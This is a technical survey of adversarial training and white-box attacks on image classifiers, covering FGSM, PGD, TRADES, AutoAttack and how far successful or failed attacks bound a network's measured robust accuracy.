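# White-box attacks on adversarially trained networks and the limits they set on robustness claims

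## Adversarial examples, white-box access and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist inputs that someone has deliberately altered. Developers attack the network during training, correct it on the altered inputs, and attack it again as its weights change. To measure how much protection this gives, researchers also attack the finished network, usually with a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the weights, the code and the defence and can compute with them freely. Most of what researchers know about the method comes from image classifiers. Any accuracy figure for such a network under attack is provisional, because a better attack could lower it.

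### Scores, loss and gradients

A neural network that classifies images takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue brightness value at each pixel, so the list has 3,072 entries, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. Layers of arithmetic with adjustable weights turn these numbers into one score per class, and a last step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability.

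A loss function measures how wrong that answer is. The usual one, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The same computation can hold the weights fixed and treat the picture as the variable, which gives 3,072 rates, one for each brightness value. Anyone who has these rates can tell whether to raise or lower each value to make the network more wrong.

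Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, 784 pixels each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 32-by-32-pixel training images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, most often used in a version with 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and the budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change a network's classification, and on ImageNet these changes were too small to see. Other networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures.

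Whether an altered picture counts as a successful attack depends on the threat model, which states the rules of the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer or, in a targeted attack, a particular wrong answer. Capabilities need a limit because without one the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Usually, the altered input x′ must stay within a distance ε of the original input x, written D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget.

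The two most common measures of the size of a change are the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With the common ℓ2 budget of 128/255, an attacker could change one value by half its range or change every value by about 2.3/255.

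Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. Real attackers are not bound by such budgets, and Carlini and colleagues call threat models of this type highly limited. They argue, however, that the rules are exact and that a network that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

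### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to simple addition. Take a score that is just a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x. If the attacker raises every input with a positive weight by ε and lowers every input with a negative weight by ε, each of the n inputs pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture with weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, that comes to

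0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

No single input contributes more than 0.0003. Random noise of the same size has far less effect than an attack because its changes mostly cancel out. If each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, the typical shift is about 0.017, roughly 55 times smaller than the attack's. Testing a network on noisy pictures therefore reveals little about its behaviour under attack.

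Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, though many consist of linear pieces joined together. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argued that they are close enough to linear for the sum to explain their weakness. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The weighted sum still shows how small changes to the input can add up, but an attacker who treats the network as linear across the whole perturbation budget will miss some of the damage they could do.

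### What the attacker knows

With white-box access, the attacker computes the input gradient directly. A black-box attacker cannot, and has two ways round the problem.

An attacker who cannot run backpropagation on a network to compute its gradients can still attack it in two ways. The first is to send queries. *ZOO* (2017) describes an attacker who feeds inputs to the target, reads its outputs, and estimates from many replies how the output responds to small changes in the input. The second is transfer, in which the attacker crafts the altered picture on a different network and hopes that it fools the target as well. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) combined the two in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They saw only the labels that a remote classifier returned, used those labels to train a substitute network, and attacked the substitute. A classifier hosted by the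 company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of the resulting pictures.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, depending on the networks and the data. Targeted attacks transfer less well. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) cites a rate of 18% for an earlier transfer attack on a commercial image service, and reports over 99% success for its own method, which needs many queries. Gray-box attackers, who know part of the system, fall between the white-box and black-box extremes.

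Researchers test with white-box attacks for two reasons. The first is practical. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that full access permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement of robustness. The second is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. A network that withstands every white-box attack within a budget also withstands every black-box attack within it, but the reverse is not necessarily true. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as new random numbers for each input, if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it through queries.

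### One step and many steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, applies the weighted-sum argument to a network:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct class, θ the weights and L the loss. The attacker computes the gradient once, takes the sign of each entry, and moves each pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its sign. For a linear classifier, this is the worst change the budget allows. A linear classifier that told threes from sevens on MNIST with 1.6% error reached 99% error under this attack, FGSM, at a large budget of 0.25.

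Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks again after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. Each step uses the gradient at the current point xₜ, and Proj moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 1. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget so that repeated runs follow different paths.

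A made-up classifier with two inputs and two classes shows the difference. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes to the inputs in units of 1/255, with a budget of 8, and let the margin, the correct class's score minus the other's, be

margin = 6 − 0.7d₁ − 0.2d₂ + 0.1d₁d₂.

The answer is correct as long as the margin is positive, and the loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), rises as the margin falls. At the unaltered picture, the margin falls at a rate of 0.7 per unit of d₁ and 0.2 per unit of d₂, so raising either input raises the loss. FGSM moves straight to (8, 8), where the product term cancels nearly all of the fall in the margin. The margin there is 5.2, so the answer is still correct. PGD with steps of 4, started from the unaltered picture for simplicity, reaches a different point.

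| Step | Direction that raises the loss | (d₁, d₂) after the step | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0, 0) | 6.0 | 0.002 |
| 1 | up, up | (4, 4) | 4.0 | 0.018 |
| 2 | up, down | (8, 0) | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| 3 | up, down | (8, −4), after cutting d₁ from 12 to 8 | −2.0 | 2.127 |
| 4 | up, down | (8, −8), after cutting d₁ from 12 to 8 | −4.4 | 4.412 |

At (4, 4) the rate for d₂ is −0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = +0.2. Its sign has flipped, so PGD reverses the direction in which it changes d₂. The answer becomes wrong at the third step, and the fourth step reaches the lowest margin within the budget. An evaluator who had tried only FGSM would have counted this picture as safe. PGD is not guaranteed to find the lowest margin either, because on a real network it can get stuck at a point where no small step lowers the margin, even though another picture within the budget has a lower one.

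### Training against the attack

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, but their search was too slow for wide use. FGSM was fast enough to make the method practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images, which they recomputed from the current weights. On MNIST, this reduced the error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. However, all of these figures measure error only against FGSM, the same single-step attack used in the adversarial training.

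Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated the aim as one problem with two parts:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change δ in S that does the most harm. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights for which even that change does little harm. The proposed method for the inner maximum is PGD, which gives the following loop.

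1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Run PGD on each image against the network's current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the attacked images.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used a budget of 8/255 and seven attack steps of 2/255, and the MNIST experiments used a budget of 0.3 and forty steps of 0.01. Step 3 relies on Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at the worst change gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum, and neither condition holds here. The empirical evidence that the loop works anyway is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

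If the true inner maximum of the loss were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. PGD finds a high loss, but perhaps not the highest, so training can reduce the loss that PGD finds while worse changes remain. To examine this problem, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They also found that networks trained on images from FGSM, a weaker attack, had no robustness to PGD at large budgets. Network size mattered too, since small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class. Their best CIFAR-10 network kept 45.8% accuracy under white-box PGD, compared with 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy.

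### TRADES and synthetic images

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the robust error into two parts: images that the network gets wrong unaltered, and images that it gets right but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where the answer changes. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

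min over θ of average [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second compares the network's probabilities on the clean image, f(x), with those on the attacked image, f(x′), and penalises any difference, regardless of the correct label. β sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. With a small network on CIFAR-10, β = 0.1 gave 91.3% clean accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack; β = 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%; β = 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. On the larger network design used by Mądry and colleagues, TRADES reached 56.61% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for their network, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower.

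The next large gain came from data. Diffusion models can produce unlimited new training images by removing noise step by step. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) found that a small network trained with such images was more robust than one with 16 times as many weights trained without them. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used TRADES with a newer generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the gain required no new photographs. Training with one million generated images gave 63.35% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. An earlier group had needed 100 million images from an older generator to reach 63.38% with the same network design.

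With 50 million pictures and a larger network, Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy at 8/255. The same network reached 65.54% robust accuracy with one million pictures, but it trained for 400 passes instead of 2,000, so the gain cannot be attributed to the extra pictures alone. The extra pictures did eliminate robust overfitting, a persistent problem in which accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while the loss on attacked training images is still improving. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) kept the same training method, TRADES with ten PGD steps of 2/255 per image, and raised the number of synthetic pictures to 300 million, or 6,000 for every real one in the CIFAR-10 training set.

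## What a successful attack proves about a network

### What robust accuracy counts

A formula makes the definition of robust accuracy exact. Take a test set of N pictures x₁, …, x_N with correct classes y₁, …, y_N. Let S be the set of allowed changes, and let f(x) now stand for the network's answer. Then

robust accuracy = (number of pictures i with f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ in S) / N.

Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. A change that causes a misclassification therefore counts against the network even if nobody ever finds it. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving a picture alone is one of the allowed changes. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) use this definition of robust accuracy for CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

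Nobody can check every allowed change to a picture. With a limit of 8/255 per value, each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 values can take up to 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or unchanged), so a single picture has up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, possible versions.

Smarter methods use the network's structure. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. Once the choice of which units are positive is fixed, the network becomes a weighted sum, and a standard method called linear programming can quickly find out whether any allowed input produces a wrong answer. But the number of on-off patterns doubles with each unit, so a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a search that fixes units only when it has to, and used it to prove properties of networks designed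 for use on aircraft. Each had 300 ReLU units, far fewer than image classifiers usually have.

*Reluplex* also stated that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof turns a logical formula into a network that can produce a certain output only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast method for all networks would therefore also be a fast way to solve all such formulas. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the proof and showed that the problem remains this hard for networks with a single layer. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proved that the defender's task of showing that no allowed input pushes the output past a threshold is also hard in general,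 even with one hidden layer and one output.

These theorems concern the worst cases, so a particular network may be easier to analyse. But in practice, exact methods do not scale to large enough networks, according to *RobustBench*, a paper by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that describes a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

### From one altered picture to an upper bound

A harmful change is easy to check, even if it was hard to find, and the check doesn't depend on how the attacker found it. Anyone who has the network can compare the altered picture with the original, confirm that the difference is within the budget, and run the network once on the altered picture.

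Mądry and colleagues ran a public contest, the *MNIST Challenge* (2017), in which entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 MNIST test images. A script checked that no pixel value had changed by more than 0.3 and recorded the network's answers. The organisers kept the weights secret for the first few months, but they published a SHA-256 hash of the file, a short fingerprint that would expose any later swap of the network.

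Now let rᵢ be 1 if the network withstands every allowed change to picture i, and 0 if it does not. Let aᵢ be 1 if it withstood the changes that a particular attack tried. When the attack succeeds, aᵢ is 0, and rᵢ must be 0 too, because a harmful change exists. When the attack fails, aᵢ is 1 and rᵢ could be either. So rᵢ ≤ aᵢ for every picture, and averaging over the test set gives

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

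Even a poor attack, if it succeeds, gives a true upper bound on the network's robustness, but the bound is too high to be of much use. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner described two ways to evaluate a network. One is to attack it, and the other is to prove a lower bound, as certificates do.

Accuracy on a random sample of clean pictures is as likely to be too high as too low, but accuracy under attack tends to be too high, because an attack can miss harmful changes while any it finds are real. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the gap between the true and the measured risk "obscurity". A network has high obscurity to an attack if the attack misses many harmful inputs.

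### Taking the worst case image by image

Suppose a network classifies ten unaltered images correctly and two attacks use the same threat model. Attack A makes the network misclassify images 1 to 4, and attack B makes it misclassify images 3 to 6.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
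| Attack B | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 60% |
| Either attack | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 40% |

Each of the two attacks leaves 60% accuracy, so their average is also 60%. But together they fool six of the ten images, so robust accuracy is at most 40%. The correct procedure is to take the worst result for each image and then average over images. A third attack that fooled only image 9 would look weak because it would leave 90% accuracy on its own, but it would lower the bound to 30%.

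AutoAttack applies this rule by running its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This gives the same total as running all four on every image but takes less computation. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) applies the same rule to networks that label every pixel of an image, running three attacks and keeping the most damaging result for each image. The ten-image example exaggerates the usual effect. Carlini and colleagues note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to the image-by-image figure.

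Averaging over attacks can rank defences in the wrong order. DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences, ranked defences by their average accuracy across attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, objected that on CIFAR-10 this put a weaker form of adversarial training first, although real attacks had already reduced its accuracy below that of the method of Mądry and colleagues. DeepSec also averaged over threat models. Carlini showed that its robustness scores therefore measure how often an attacker would fail after picking a threat model at random and then an attack at random, which no attacker would do.

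### The premises behind the bound

The inequality is arithmetic, but applying it to a published claim takes three premises:

1. The altered picture lies within the threat model of the claim.
2. The original label still fits the altered picture.
3. The network that gave the wrong answer is the network that the claim concerns.

If all three hold, that network fails on that picture, and the failure counts towards the bound.

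An attack breaks a robustness claim only if its changes stay within the budget the claim specifies. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence meant to withstand ℓ2 changes of size up to 1.5, which an attacker beats with ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 picture, moving every value by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 change of about 5.5, far over the limit. Carlini and colleagues consider such a result useful because it shows that the defence may have limited value in practice, but they do not count it as a break. A successful attack with a change of 4/255 does count against a claim at 8/255 in the same norm, because the larger budget contains the smaller one.

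The second premise fails when the budget is too large. DeepSec tested ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.6. Carlini points out that a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any picture solid grey, since every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the middle. A network that stops answering "cat" when shown a grey square has made no mistake, but the formula for robust accuracy would still count a failure because it keeps the label y fixed. Researchers choose standard budgets such as 8/255 so that the correct label should stay the same, though it may change for a few pictures even then.

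The third premise is easy to violate by accident. DeepSec's developers rebuilt the defence of Mądry and colleagues, and Carlini found at least three departures from the original. The rebuilt version mixed clean pictures into the training, used a small network instead of a large one, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. Attacks on the rebuilt network put an upper bound on the robustness of that network only. Carlini and colleagues therefore urge developers to release the exact weights they evaluated as well as the training code. They mention one team that spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as it spent attacking them.

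Some audits deliberately break the third premise to learn about a training method. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) gave wrong labels to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, chosen because they seemed to lie close to a decision boundary. They then trained a network with the method of Mądry and colleagues. Where the network had learned the wrong label, they looked for a change within 8/255 that restored the right one, and they found one for 91.10% of these images. A conventional attack at the same budget made the network misclassify 36.82% of the ordinary images it had classified correctly. The gap shows that the training protects some images much less than others, but 91.10% is not a failure rate for normal test images, because Jung and Szyller picked vulnerable images and pushed them back towards their true class.

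The argument also assumes that the network always gives the same answer for the same picture. Some defences add new random noise to the input on each run, so an altered picture may fool the network on one run and not on the next. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) concludes that a fixed set of adversarial examples is then no longer meaningful, and the evaluator has to specify how many tries the attacker gets. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show how much the number of tries matters in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If a network classifies an altered picture correctly with probability p on each independent run, the probability that it is correct on all N runs is p^N. With p = 0.99 and 100 tries, that is about 37%. Lucas and colleagues recommend fixing the noise in advance, so that each altered picture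 can be checked again. The *RobustBench* leaderboard excludes randomised classifiers.

How much one successful attack refutes depends on the claim. A certificate guarantees that no allowed change to a given picture alters the answer, so a single valid counterexample refutes it. An accuracy figure already allows for some failures, as Jung and Szyller point out. In the ten-image example, attack A fools the network on four images, which is consistent with a claim of at least 60% robust accuracy. A success on the fifth image refutes that claim. The statement that accuracy was 60% under attack A remains true regardless of the results of other attacks, because it only reports an experiment.

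### Why a failed attack proves less

A successful attack shows that an attacker with the same access can repeat it. If an attack fails, either no harmful change exists or the search missed it. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which studies attacks that reword a text, likewise treats a successful rewording as proof of vulnerability and recommends reporting a failed attack together with the search procedure used.

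Searches can fail for dull reasons, even on ordinary networks with no defence at all. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, identified three of them:

- The loss may be so close to zero that rounding errors in the computer spoil the gradient.
- Units may switch on or off as the picture changes, so that the gradient at the starting point is no longer accurate.
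- The attack may simply need more steps.

In one comparison, a network trained with an unusually heavy penalty on large weights kept 7.11% accuracy under five steps of PGD, while a network without the penalty kept 0.12%. After 100 steps, the first network was below 0.1% as well. Anyone who had stopped at five steps would have wrongly concluded that the penalty made the network more robust.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack was likely to find a harmful change when one existed. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that a harmful change to some picture exists. If the attack finds such changes 95% of the time when they exist, its failure lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds them only 20% of the time, its failure lowers the probability to about 44%. These detection rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for large networks.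 Uesato and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to ask whether their test would detect harmful inputs if the network had any.

### What white-box access adds

Robust accuracy does not depend on what the attacker knows, because the set S contains the same changes whether the attacker has the weights or can only send queries. Knowledge affects how easily the attacker finds a harmful change. A black-box success therefore lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy just as much as a white-box one.

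An attacker with white-box access can also use every black-box method, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack within the same budget. In practice, a white-box attack may be weaker than a black-box one because it makes poor use of the weights.

The *MNIST Challenge* leaderboard, which closed to new entries in May 2022, lists attacks on the same network made with and without access to its weights. The best attack from the period when the weights were secret reduced accuracy to 92.76%. FGSM was weaker even with full access, leaving accuracy at 96.36%. PGD with 100 steps reduced it to 92.52%, and using 50 random restarts reduced it to 89.62%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 88.25% and beat several gradient-based methods. The lowest result was 88.00%, so every other entry overestimated the network's robust accuracy.

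When a black-box attack succeeds on images that white-box attacks miss, evaluators have a reason to test the network further. Carlini and colleagues regard this pattern as strong evidence of gradient masking. One network on the *RobustBench* leaderboard had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, AutoAttack's black-box component, had fooled the network on many images that the white-box components missed. They ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

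### Sampling error

The upper bound is exact for the pictures that the evaluator attacked. Extending it to other pictures of the same kind brings in ordinary sampling error. Bartoldson and colleagues, for example, trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.7371 × 0.2629 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9 percentage points either way. With 1,000 images it would be about 2.7 points.

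This margin covers only the error from choosing test pictures at random, not the error from harmful changes that AutoAttack missed. Four times as many pictures would halve the margin, but only a better attack or a proof can reduce the second error. A true robust accuracy of 70% for this network would lie well outside the margin and still be consistent with the experiment.

### Three kinds of upper limit

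Researchers use "limit" for quantities that differ in what they apply to and in what could change them.

| Term | What it applies to | Where it comes from | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | One trained network | Attacks on that network | A better attack lowers it |
| Plateau | One training method, however far developers scale it up | A trend fitted to networks of different sizes | New measurements or a new method |
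| Task limit | Every possible classifier for a dataset and threat model | The data and the allowed changes | A different dataset or threat model |

Suppose attacks have put an upper bound of 70% on a network's robust accuracy, the trend for its training method levels off at 90%, and the task limit is 97%. A new attack that lowers the bound to 65% does not affect the task limit, because another classifier might still reach 97%. It could lower the predicted plateau if it also did better against the other networks in the trend, since researchers fit such trends to accuracy under attack. Measured accuracy under attack can also exceed the task limit. If a network scored 98% on this task, the attack must have missed some adversarial examples, or the test images were an unusually easy sample.

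### Two meanings of "broken"

Researchers call a defence broken whether an attack has reduced its robustness or removed it. Four years of entries to the *MNIST Challenge* lowered the network's measured robustness from 89.62% to 88.00%, so most of it remained. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produces, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded against it on every image they tried.

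Uesato and colleagues found the same contrast within one set of experiments. A defence that cleans up each picture with a second network had kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet when evaluated in the original style, with the attacker working on the undefended classifier. When they ran PGD on the cleaning network and the classifier together, accuracy fell to 0%. They also attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that had kept 47% accuracy under PGD. Their gradient-free attack left 51%, and only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not the new attack. Counting only the images that the network classified correctly under both attacks therefore lowered the bound to about 46.8%.

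## How white-box attacks on adversarially trained networks work

Developers train these networks with PGD, which is still a fairly strong attack on them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) reports that PGD with 20 steps and 10 restarts leaves the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 45.21% accuracy. By 2020, better attacks had reduced this to about 44%. On some other networks, plain PGD misses far more adversarial examples. It keeps the same step size throughout, its random starting points are too similar, and the loss it maximizes can rise without the network's prediction changing.

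### Three losses

Let zⱼ be the network's score for class j, and let y be the correct class. Attackers mostly use one of three losses and try to make it as large as possible:

cross-entropy: CE = −z_y + ln( Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) )

Carlini-Wagner margin: CW = −z_y + max over i ≠ y of zᵢ

difference of logits ratio: DLR = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. The margin loss is the best wrong score minus the correct score, so it is positive exactly when the network answers wrongly. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced the third loss in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. This loss divides the margin loss by z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎.

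Cross-entropy and the margin loss always rise together when there are two classes, but with ten, one can rise without the other. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) show this in *SDM* with two altered versions of one picture. Both lie within 8/255 of the original, whose correct class is 4. The margin and DLR values below follow from the scores the paper lists.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
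| Probability on the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest probability on a wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Margin loss | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| DLR loss | −0.358 | 0.135 |
| Network's answer | correct | wrong |

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so it is −ln 0.3025 = 1.196 for version A and −ln 0.3474 = 1.057 for version B. In version A, the other 70% is spread over nine classes, and none of them overtakes class 4, so the attack fails. In version B, most of the remaining probability is on class 6, and the attack succeeds. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would nevertheless choose A, while one maximising either of the other two losses would choose B. With ten classes, a prediction can be either correct or incorrect at any cross-entropy between ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Below that range, the prediction must be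 correct because the correct class has more than half the probability. Above it, the prediction must be wrong because the correct class has less than a tenth.

The example also weakens Mądry and colleagues' conjecture that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. PGD restarts can all end at similar cross-entropy losses and still miss a picture like B, which has a lower loss yet fools the network.

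Liu and colleagues compared PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, holding both to the same budget. Carlini-Wagner succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, even though PGD's failed attempts on those images had a loss 0.105 higher on average than Carlini-Wagner's successful ones. Across their settings, PGD failed in this way on 1.5% to 3% of images.

Cross-entropy has a second weakness. Rounding errors can spoil its gradient when the loss is close to zero, and the formula for the gradient shows why:

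∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of class i. If the network is almost certain of the correct class, every coefficient is close to zero. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing a single answer. The margin loss avoids the exponentials, and in the DLR loss the factor cancels out. On one network with 81.30% clean accuracy, Croce and Hein were left with 79.67% after an attack on cross-entropy and 41.16% after one on a version of the DLR loss.

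Carlini and Wagner found that cross-entropy was the worst of seven losses for attacking ordinary networks. Its gradient was typically about a millionth near the original picture and about one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single setting suited the whole search. Lee and Chandrakasan later ran the same kind of attack on two small CIFAR-10 networks. The attack always succeeded when its loss used the networks' scores directly, but with cross-entropy it failed on images where the loss was zero.

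None of the three losses is best on every network. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss is the most reliable on average but sometimes does worse than cross-entropy. In the same paper, switching from one loss to another within a single run lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points for cross-entropy with the margin loss and 1.39 points for cross-entropy with DLR.

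### Auto-PGD's step size

Large steps jump over good points, and small ones leave the attack stuck near the start. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) found that iterative attacks without restarts were highly sensitive to step size, and they did better without extra computation by drawing step sizes at random. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven fixed step sizes, on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from the developers of TRADES. The loss soon levelled off, and their own method, Auto-PGD, reached higher values.

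1. Start with a step of 2ε. At a budget of 8/255 that is 16/255, enough to cross the whole allowed range in one move.
2. Move to a point that combines the new gradient step, with weight 0.75, and the previous movement, with weight 0.25. This momentum steadies the path while the steps are large.
3. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it too if the last checkpoint left the step size alone and the best loss has not improved since.
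4. After halving, go back to the best point found so far and continue from there.

With 100 steps, the checkpoints come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At the first checkpoint, the attack keeps its large step size only if at least 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. If every checkpoint halves the step size, the final step size is a sixteenth of 1/255. The evaluator chooses only the total number of steps. With a larger total, the exploring phase is longer, and the loss rises more slowly but ends higher.

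Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, on 37 with the margin loss and on 35 with DLR. Its average gains over the best single version were small, between 0.8 and 1.9 points. The choice of loss mattered more. Auto-PGD left an average of 54.00% accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. But some of these networks had unusable gradients, which makes cross-entropy look worse than it would on adversarially trained networks alone.

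### Starting points and target classes

Restarting from a new random point is the simplest way to help an attack that gets stuck, and adding more steps does not replace it. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who also used 1,000 restarts measured 52.9%. That test used 1,000 images, so its sampling margin is about three points either way. AutoAttack later gave 54.92% on all 10,000 test images.

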